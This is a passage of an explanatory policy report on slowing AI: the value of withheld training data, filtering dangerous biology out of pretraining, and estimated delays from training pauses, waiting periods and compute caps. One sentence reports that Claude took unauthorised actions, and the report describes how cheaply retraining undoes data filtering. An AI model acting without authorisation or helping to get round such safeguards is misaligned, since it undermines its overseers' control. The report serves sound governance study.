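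Restricting which models may produce the data would target distillation more directly. Inspectors would need records of where each batch came from, because they can rarely tell from the text alone which model produced it. A limit by subject could allow synthetic medical notes but prohibit synthetic programming tasks, though it would raise the same questions about borderline cases as the code cap.

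A list of approved datasets would be easier to check. The parties could agree on particular versions, such as a web archive from before chatbots became common, and publish a hash of each one. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that a developer had used those files and nothing else. But models would lack information about recent events, and a hospital would need approval to add its own records. The parties could also approve individual programs and scoring rules for practice environments.

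Inspectors could still enforce lists of approved training data only on the training runs they can see. A hidden project could start from an open-weight model already trained on trillions of tokens and generate the rest of its training data itself.

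## How much AI models lose when training data is withheld

If an agreement kept a large part of today's training data from developers, their models would get worse, but perhaps by less than expected, because developers can reuse the text they still have and most facts appear on many websites. Removing nearly everything on one narrow subject does much more damage to a model's ability in that subject, which matters if the aim is to prevent a particular dangerous skill.

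### What half the data is worth

The best-known estimate of the value of training data comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla project. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting the next token. Lower is better.
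- E is the error that even a perfect model would make. The estimate was 1.69.
- N is the number of weights, and A/N^α is the extra error from having too few of them. A was 406.4 and α was 0.34.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra error from having too little data. B was 410.7 and β was 0.28.

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that amount of data, the last term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or about 0.163. With half the data, the term would be 0.198, so the loss would rise from about 1.937 to 1.972. The model would then give the correct next token about 3% less probability on average.

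The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from a graph and found that the published formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the constants too much. With the corrected constants, halving the data adds only about 0.022 to the loss. The project's main advice, to increase weights and tokens at the same rate, still holds, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it.

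A developer who is short of data can also use the spare compute to train a larger model. Training compute depends on N × D, so doubling the weights and halving the data leaves it unchanged. The next table applies the formula to a model like Chinchilla.

| Data withheld | Added loss, 2022 constants | Added loss, corrected constants | Corrected constants, larger model at the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
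| 8% | 0.004 | 0.002 | Under 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| 90% | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.054 |

By this calculation, losing half the data and training a larger model would set a developer back about as much as losing 14% of their compute. Losing 90% of the data would be like losing about four fifths of the compute. These figures overstate the loss because they assume that nobody uses any text twice. However, larger models cost more to run. The table also extrapolates, since the original experiments stopped at 16 billion weights and 500 billion tokens.

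The formula also counts all text as equally useful, so its result is the same whether the missing half is spam or contains every medical textbook. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) adds that loss is an imperfect guide to performance on actual tasks. Researchers have to train a model without the restricted data to find out what a particular restriction would do.

### Training without refused or unlicensed text

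In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed all FineWeb-Edu pages from websites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, which made up 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the full collection and the other on the reduced one, using 100 billion tokens for each model.

The model trained without the refused sites averaged 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%. The difference is probably noise, because leaving out one of the tests reverses the order. A third model was trained without the refused sites or 1,158 news publishers, which removed another 4% of the tokens, and it averaged 42.6%.

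Removing a website from the training data doesn't remove everything it published. Passages from the New York Times, for example, appeared in 0.354% of the documents before filtering and still appeared in 0.267% afterward, mostly because other sites had republished them.

The refusals affected some areas more than others. Models trained without the sites that refused did worse on facts from tables and lists, on false claims that people wrote to mislead AI models, and on medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without those sites and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the missing medical pages. Restoring the pages raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of public health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. Restoring news or mathematics pages made no consistent difference.

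Both models were small, and on some tests they did little better than guessing. They each scored about 20% on a test with five answer choices per question, so that test could not have revealed any loss. Larger models might make better use of the missing pages.

A much stricter rule would allow only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have licensed for anyone to use. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and open-source code. They trained Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens from this collection and compared it with five models of the same size trained on the same amount of mostly unlicensed text.

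Comma averaged 54.7% on eleven tests, slightly above each of the five comparison models, which ranged from 48.6% to 54.5%. Results varied much more by subject. The table compares Comma with Meta's first Llama model, one of the five, and with Qwen3, a newer model of similar size that was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

| Test | Comma | Llama 1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 42.4% | 34.8% | 77.0% |
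| Programming (HumanEval) | 36.5% | 19.9% | 94.5% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 62.6% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 70.8% | 77.2% | 78.2% |
| Average of all eleven | 54.7% | 53.4% | 71.3% |

Comma did well in subjects that research papers and open-source code cover. It did badly on everyday life, probably because people rarely put an open licence on personal blogs or articles about hobbies and sport.

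The five comparison models date from 2023, and developers have since become better at selecting data, so the comparison makes licensed text look more competitive than it is. In a fairer test, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on different collections. The model trained on licensed text scored 40.8% on average, and the one trained on FineWeb scored 43.7%. Most of that gap came from tests of everyday situations and physical common sense, while scores on academic subjects were almost equal.

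A rule like this would be harder on a leading developer than on a small one. After filtering, the collection contained about 1.8 terabytes of text, or roughly 460 billion tokens. A developer matching the nearly 15 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3 would have to train on it more than 30 times. The supply is growing, though, and about half of the collection dates from after 2020.

### Substitutes for missing text

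The simplest substitute is to train on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, but further passes add less and less. Kandpal and colleagues trained a second version of Comma on 2 trillion tokens by repeating the same mixture, using some sources up to 16 times. Its average score rose from 54.7% to 57.4% and its programming score from 36.5% to 44.2%, but its score on the harder of two sets of science questions fell. They think a mixture with less repetition would have done better.

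Developers who lost access to good text could also make up for some of it with text they now discard as low quality. Kandpal and colleagues kept only about a quarter of what they had collected, and commercial developers discard a great deal of web text too. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) concluded that "with enough compute, the best data filter is no data filter" after studying developers who have plenty of compute but little data.

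Training a larger model, repeating text and using low-quality text all take more compute for the same improvement, so they would help a developer much less if an agreement also limited its compute. A data restriction would therefore probably do more alongside a compute cap than in place of one.

Synthetic data can help a model learn more from a limited amount of text. In 2025 Moonshot AI compared two ways of training a model on the same encyclopaedia articles. Training on the originals ten times gave a score of about 24% on a test of factual knowledge, while training once on each of ten rewritten versions gave about 29%. Rewriting presents the same facts in more varied ways, but it cannot supply facts missing from the articles. When each generation of models trains only on the output of earlier ones, the models gradually lose rare information. Keeping human text in the training data largely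 prevents this.

Synthetic data could also undo a restriction, because a model trained on forbidden text can pass on some of what it learned through the text it generates. Kandpal and colleagues left all text written by AI models out of their dataset because it was unclear whether anyone could openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. An agreement would need a similar rule excluding AI-written text.

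Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 and using problems whose answers a program could check, without showing it any worked solutions written by people. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Even R1-Zero depended on the trillions of tokens from which DeepSeek-V3 had already learned language and mathematics. Its training method also works best where answers are quick and easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. A program can't easily tell whether a legal argument is persuasive, and testing a biological prediction may take weeks in a laboratory. Human data will probably remain more important in such fields. Bengio and colleagues still list a data shortage among the things that could slow AI progress before 2030.

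### Removing one dangerous subject

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. The paper used harmless questions on related topics as a stand-in for the most dangerous knowledge.

The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the milder version, a small AI model then reviewed some of these documents and put the harmless ones back. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

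O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the training data. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology. They did somewhat better when they could see all the answers together, perhaps because some wrong answers are easy to rule out without knowing any biology. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

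The effect of filtering also survived more further training than earlier safeguards did. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or try to make it forget what it knows, and a little further training can undo either. The filtered models withstood about 300 million tokens of training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards tested. That is still very little compared with the original training run, and someone with the right data could easily afford it.

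The data may be harder to get than the compute. The question sets and texts that researchers use as a stand-in for dangerous material cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. A filtered model can still use information it is given, so access to a search engine may make up for some of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who could find the information by searching would need the model less.

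Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied whether filtering still works as models grow. They removed medicine from the training data, as a harmless stand-in, and tried to preserve the rest of biology. They cut individual medical words and passages rather than whole documents, which kept more of the useful surrounding text.

The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, did as poorly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in compute. Both effects grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine much faster than the filtered ones.

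The 7,000-fold figure measures how well the model predicts medical text. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this measure somewhat favours their method, but other tests also showed a large loss. The filtered model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and its written answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often. Its scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

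Some models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without proteins from viruses. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. As the models grew, those trained without viral data improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

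Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and for some others it was barely measurable. Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all the lost ability by training the filtered models on the missing proteins, which took less than $100 of chip time even for the largest model. Larger models cost more to retrain, but the cost would have to rise enormously before it deterred anyone who already had the data.

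### Controlling biological data at its source

People who have the missing data can restore what a model lost, so some researchers want to control access to the data itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for such controls, and more than 100 researchers have endorsed the idea of keeping increasingly capable biological AI from being misused. According to Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026), the proposal would leave most biological data open and protect only a narrow band that makes misuse considerably easier, much as health records are protected now.

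*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-level scheme that ties the strictness of controls to how much the data would add to a model's dangerous abilities, such as predicting which variants of a pathogen would spread more easily. Pannu (2025), who worked on both papers, recommended in testimony to Congress that the White House's science office draw up a targeted framework for biological data.

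Controls like these would work best on unpublished data. Many viral sequences are already in public databases, and Maiwald and colleagues used one of these databases for their experiments. New measurements of what particular mutations do would be easier to control, since a few laboratories produce them and each can decide who gets a copy.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that restricting even a small set of data could matter in an emergency. In January 2020 scientists put the genome of the new coronavirus online, and vaccine designers began work within days. If researchers had needed to apply for access, even a short wait could have been harmful. A control scheme would therefore need a fast exception for outbreaks, and officials would have to decide when to use it before they knew how serious the outbreak was.

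Another approach is to control who can use the finished tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends checking users' identities and reasons for access, with stricter checks for riskier tools. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that this would also make it possible to oversee how people use the tools. Such checks do not work for open models, so filtering and data controls matter more for those models. Some developers already filter voluntarily. For example, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the genomes used to train the open model.

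### Slowing all progress or one skill

Fan and colleagues removed about 8% of their tokens, which came from websites that refused crawlers, and found almost no effect on general ability. O'Brien and colleagues removed a similar share of their documents with a biology filter and reduced a model's knowledge of one subject to near chance on some tests. The results differ mainly because the websites that refused crawlers covered many subjects that other sites also covered, while the biology filter removed nearly every document from which the model could have learned the subject.

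A restriction on data would therefore have to be very large to slow general progress. According to the formula, even losing 90% of the data would have about the same effect as losing four fifths of the compute, and training repeatedly on the remaining text would reduce the damage. Rathi and Radford's filter had the same effect as a 7,000-fold cut in compute, but only in medicine.

Narrow filtering is weak in a different way, because it depends on the developer's cooperation. It can make an openly released model less useful to a criminal who has neither the missing data nor the skill to use it, but a government that wants the dangerous ability can train a model on all the data it has. Filtering could still be worth including in an agreement because it puts little burden on honest developers and does not require them to slow down in other fields.

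AI research is the skill that matters most for the pace of AI, and it would be much harder to remove than knowledge of medicine or virology. It draws on programming, mathematics and general reasoning, which models also need for ordinary work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas programming is a broad skill that appears in many. Even a ban on unlicensed text would leave a lot of good code, as Comma's results show, and reinforcement learning works particularly well on problems whose answers a computer can check, including many in programming and mathematics.

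Scher's proposed 5% limit on code would therefore have to overcome the substitutes that work best. It would also make models worse at coding, one of the jobs companies most want them to do. None of these experiments tried to remove AI research from a model's training data, so nobody knows how much general ability a model would lose without it.

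## How long different agreements could delay AI

No government has tried to stop AI research, so estimates of how long a restriction would delay AI come from calculations and models. They range from a few days for one company's late training run to decades for a well-enforced international ban.

### A worked example

Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, an unmonitored training run of just under 10^22 FLOP could do the work of one at the 10^24 limit once methods became a hundred times more efficient. A simple formula estimates how many years that would take:

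years = ln(100) / (s^λ × ln g)

- g is the yearly gain in efficiency without a ban, so 3 means that methods become three times as efficient.
- s is the share of research effort that continues under the ban.
- λ describes how strongly progress depends on effort. If λ is 1, half the effort brings half the progress. If it is lower, half the effort brings more than half the progress, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work.

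In the next table, λ is 0.5, so a ban that leaves 10% of the effort slows progress to about a third of its normal pace, and one that leaves 1% slows it to a tenth.

| Yearly gain without a ban | No ban | 10% of effort remains | 1% of effort remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 13 years | 42 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 6.3 years | 20 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 3.6 years | 11 years |

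If 10% of the research effort remains, the ban delays AI by about nine years at the lowest rate of progress but by less than two and a half at the highest. A small project catching up with existing models would probably improve at one of the higher rates, partly through distillation, which a research ban might slow less than the formula implies.

The 1–10% range for the remaining effort is Scher's informal guess. Scher calls it speculative and expects the figure to depend on how credible the enforcement is. The value of λ is also uncertain, and the estimated delay depends heavily on it.

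| λ | 3-fold gain, 10% effort | 3-fold gain, 1% effort | 60-fold gain, 10% effort | 60-fold gain, 1% effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.4 years | 17 years | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.5 | 13 years | 42 years | 3.6 years | 11 years |
| 1 | 42 years | 419 years | 11 years | 112 years |

These figures show why weak enforcement gives up so much of the possible delay. Reducing the remaining effort from 10% to 1% slows progress by the same factor as reducing it from 100% to 10%. The figures should not be treated as forecasts.

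The formula also leaves out two things that work in opposite directions. One would lengthen the delay. Past gains came while companies were expanding their research, and a ban would end that growth while ideas kept getting harder to find as researchers used up the easy ones. With Tadepalli's central estimate of this effect, the hundredfold gain would take about three and a half times as long, or 47 years instead of 13.

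AI systems could make the delay much shorter, because they also contribute to research effort. If a ban drove away 90% of researchers but AI made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, total effort would stay the same and the ban would cause no delay.

### What Anthropic promised in November 2026

The measures companies have adopted themselves are much smaller. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

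Anthropic will also experiment with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Anthropic had already paused some training that summer after Claude took unauthorised actions, and had moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped development altogether.

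*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It instead proposes a law that would slow the development of the most advanced models and require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. The law would include a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

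### Why a late training run costs so little time

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The delay is so short because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can still test new methods, prepare data and improve existing models. The training run that starts in January can therefore use better methods than a November run could have, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

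AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme views of what happens after a pause. In one, the company quickly returns to the level it would have reached anyway, so the pause causes no lasting delay. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so a six-week pause causes a six-week delay. Lifland's estimate is close to the first view, since a delay of two or three days is about 6% of six weeks.

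Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, since a company can give up a valuable part of its lead and still barely affect when somebody builds a dangerous model.

### Waiting before using a new model for research

A waiting period could delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it would apply to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

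Lifland gets similar results for earlier milestones. A 14-day wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they come from the same model as Gould and Bostock's, so the two sets of estimates do not independently confirm each other.

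Research continues during a wait because the company can keep using the previous model. If that model is two months old and nearly as good as the new one, the research goes nearly as fast.

A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the best AI model that researchers may use:

speed of research now = k × ability of the best model finished before the wait began

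Here k is a constant. For short waits, the total delay is then roughly

delay ≈ wait × ln(total speed-up of research)

If AI would otherwise speed up research eightfold before superintelligence arrives, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 29 days and a 60-day wait by about 125 days. The eightfold speed-up is an assumption, chosen to give results close to the published ones. Under the formula, the delay can be longer than the wait because the company loses roughly one more waiting period each time research becomes about 2.7 times as fast.

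The AI Futures Project's suggestion that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research would have a much larger effect. If research speed would otherwise double every six months, the same calculation gives a delay of about 15 months. (The short formula would give nearly 19 months, because it becomes inaccurate for long waits.)

Such a rule burdens companies little while AI contributes little to research, and much more once AI does most of it. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage because its researchers think extra time is most valuable late in the process, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety work. The public would probably also get each model before the company used it for research, which would give society more warning of what was coming.

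*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most detailed version of a rule to delay companies' internal use of new models. A company would file a hash of each version of a model with an auditor. It would then have to wait at least 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, before using that version internally for anything except safety testing. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if a new model could help stop an older one that was causing harm.

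The company could keep training a model during the wait. Blocking training as well would lengthen the delay, but it would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Better methods would also accumulate while companies waited.

Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might try to avoid the waiting period by making many small improvements. Under annawang's version, auditors would compare each model with the last one that had completed its wait, so small improvements would eventually add up and trigger a new wait. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every improvement, however small, from January 2027.

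Auditors would also have to decide whether a use of AI counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with practice. The group would allow exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research only if companies could not easily abuse them.

### How others responded

In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that gaining even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not gain that much time. A government agency could lengthen the wait, but in the simple calculation even a nine-month wait produces a delay at the lower end of Amodei's one-to-two-year range.

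Olle Häggström (2026), a mathematician who writes about AI risk, was much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, and argues that Amodei's offer amounts to slowing down to 85 when the driver needs to stop. He assumes there might be six more generations of Claude once AI starts improving itself rapidly. A delay of fourteen days for each would total 84 days.

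Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it gives Anthropic some practice with the technique, but wants a much longer one. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time the world needs. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, while Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the United States could be enough.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, but calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". In a more favourable comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If they stay there, the move could slow the company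 for longer than the training delay, but the estimate of two or three days does not include this effect.

### Limiting compute for research

A limit on the compute that companies use to improve their models affects research every day, even when no new model is due. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping this use at 15% of each company's total compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of rapid AI self-improvement by a year.

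In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute to develop capabilities, 19% to serve customers, and small amounts for safety and other purposes. Capping the share for capabilities at 15% would cut that compute by more than three quarters. The company could use the freed compute to serve more customers or do more safety research, so it would not have to leave expensive chips idle.

To make the cap enforceable, each company would record every computing job, including who ran it, which chips it used and how long it took. It would convert the hours into a common unit, because some chips are much faster than others. AI systems and human staff would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and an independent auditor would check the results before the company published them.

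Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also makes a model safer. Nobody would have to decide whether a project is mainly about safety, although borderline cases would remain. Their definition includes experiments, training, generating or filtering data, and running AI systems that help with any of these, as well as conversations with customers if the company later trains a model on them. A dishonest company could hide some chips from the auditor or mislabel what it ran on others.

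The cap is a percentage, so the compute it allows would rise as a company bought more chips. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a version of the AI Futures Project's model in which compute grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, a company that cut the share of its compute used for capabilities from 64% to 15% would take about 17 months to return to the amount it used before the cut. It would still be behind where it would have been without the cap.

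*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard limit on each company's total compute for research and development. Companies would also pay a tax that rose as they approached the limit, and a separate limit on single training runs would make evasion harder. The essay recommends this approach over a six-month pause in training, and argues that a slowdown should give society more time at the capability levels where it can do most to reduce the risks.

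By that standard, a constant percentage cap has a drawback because, according to the AI Futures Project, it gains most of its extra time early, when AI is less capable. This would be less of a problem if companies had poor security, since the early delay would leave foreign competitors only weaker models to steal or distil.

Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain capabilities until their safety and security have improved. This delay could range from nothing to many years, depending on how quickly the safety work succeeded. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project described a well-run system based on risk assessments as ideal but difficult to carry out. By December it considered compute caps a better choice for now.

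### If compute grows more slowly

Past progress offers another way to estimate the effect of a compute limit. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, while the compute for research and training also grew exponentially.

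They assume that ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that the compute available for experiments determines how quickly methods improve. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. In the long run, this gives

growth in time horizon = c × growth in compute

where c is a constant that they estimate from OpenAI's past. If compute growth halves, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month would then require about five years instead of two and a half.

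Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that could complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% reliability on such tasks would take seven years longer than the old trend suggests. The second delay is longer because more of the progress needed to reach 80% would happen after compute growth has slowed.

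These delays come from ordinary spending plans, without any agreement. An agreement that stopped compute growth completely would, by the same formula, eventually bring progress almost to a halt, but not immediately, because researchers could keep finding better methods with the chips they had.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that only compute limits the discovery of new methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on the same chips. If compute became a serious obstacle only late in such an explosion, as Forethought argues, a limit on chips would cause a shorter delay.

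Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. In both families, time horizon rose with compute along a similar trend over about four orders of magnitude. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, though less so after the researchers adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. They call this evidence limited, and it does not test whether experiments depend more on compute than on researchers.

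Compute growth may slow down even without an agreement. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each further tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute takes an extra year to arrange. Some of the delay after an agreement would then have happened anyway, so governments should not count it among the agreement's benefits. Companies could postpone the effect of this slowdown for a year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training.

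### Pauses and an international halt

A complete US pause on improving frontier models would stop the leading companies, but how long it delayed AI worldwide would depend mainly on China. If Chinese companies took about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the most advanced models in the world would stay at about the same level for that year. The United States would then have to either resume development or extend the pause and fall behind.

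Lifland would use that time to negotiate. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to agree on an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to build superintelligence, American companies would continue as slowly as they could without losing their lead, while the government tried to slow China too.

An international halt could last much longer because competitors would stop as well. The ten-year delay in Plan A is part of the scenario, not a model's prediction of how well such an agreement would work. Scher and colleagues hope for a halt of decades if necessary, but the figures in the worked example suggest that would be difficult if methods kept improving quickly.

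The next table compares these measures. The estimates refer to different milestones, so small differences between them mean little.

| Measure | How it slows progress | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run six weeks late | One model arrives later | Research continues in the meantime | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Researchers use slightly older AI | AI speeds up research a great deal | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
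| 60-day wait for every new model | Researchers use older AI | AI speeds up research a great deal | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| Only models at least nine months old | Researchers use much older AI | Research speed would double every six months | About 15 months (simple calculation) |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities | Fewer experiments and smaller training runs | Companies report their compute honestly | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |
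| American pause | Leading companies stop | China needs a year to catch up | About a year |
| International halt, 10% of research effort left | Small projects improve their methods more slowly | λ is 0.5 and limits on large runs hold | 2–9 years (worked example) |
| International halt, 1% of research effort left | Small projects improve their methods much more slowly | λ is 0.5 and limits on large runs hold | 10–38 years (worked example) |

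The last two rows show how much longer it would take before an unmonitored run could match today's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Superintelligence would probably take longer, since it would need more compute than that.

### What the models assume

The published estimates for late training runs, waiting periods and the 15% cap all come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model. That model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts when AI will fully automate coding and reach superintelligence. It has 33 adjustable numbers, including how quickly AI systems improve at research and how much progress depends on compute for experiments. If one of the important numbers is wrong, all these estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

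One such number is how fast AI gets better at research judgement, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and interpret the results. The model assumes this judgement improves quickly. In ronbodkin's version, AI quickly learns which small results will hold in larger experiments, because researchers can measure that, but it learns much more slowly which results will be valuable in the real world.

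This change delays the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. That is about five times the delay from a 60-day wait.

A simpler model also gives later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight adjustable numbers and predicts that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research in late 2032. It predicts extremely powerful AI by 2035 even if AI never develops superhuman research judgement. METR published the model in February 2026, nine months before its assessment of Anthropic. Several forecasters brought their dates forward after reading that assessment, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

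A software-driven intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It would require AI to do more kinds of research and to become cheaper to run. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The simulations leave out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could make an explosion less likely.

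The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating individual research tasks will lead to an explosion. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster and still need human engineers. Narayanan expects something similar in AI research, because people will still have to do any work between tasks that can't be described precisely enough to hand over to AI. This comparison is less convincing for AI laboratories, where METR has measured faster progress, though it also found that AI still mostly helps human researchers.

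If Narayanan is right, waiting periods would cause less delay. If AI only doubles the speed of research before the next important milestone, instead of increasing it eightfold, the simple formula implies that a 60-day wait would delay that milestone by about 42 days. A limit on compute could still cause a long delay, because human researchers need chips for their experiments too.

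## Whether a delay would last

A restriction on AI tends to weaken over time. Hidden projects can collect more chips and keep everything they discover, and they need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Companies that obeyed the agreement may also make up much of the lost time once it ends.

### How a restriction weakens

Suppose a hidden project starts with 100 H100s, adds another 100 each year and doubles the efficiency of its methods every year. On the assumptions used earlier, a tenfold yearly gain would shrink to roughly this doubling if a ban left 10% of research effort. In its first year the project can perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of what training DeepSeek-R1 took. Five years later it has six times as many chips and its methods are 32 times as efficient, so a year of computing is equivalent to about 60 R1 training runs using first-year methods.

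If governments cut off the project's supply of new chips, that year would still be equivalent to about ten R1 runs. In this example, better methods weaken the agreement more than extra chips do, and inspectors who find the project can confiscate the chips but not the methods.

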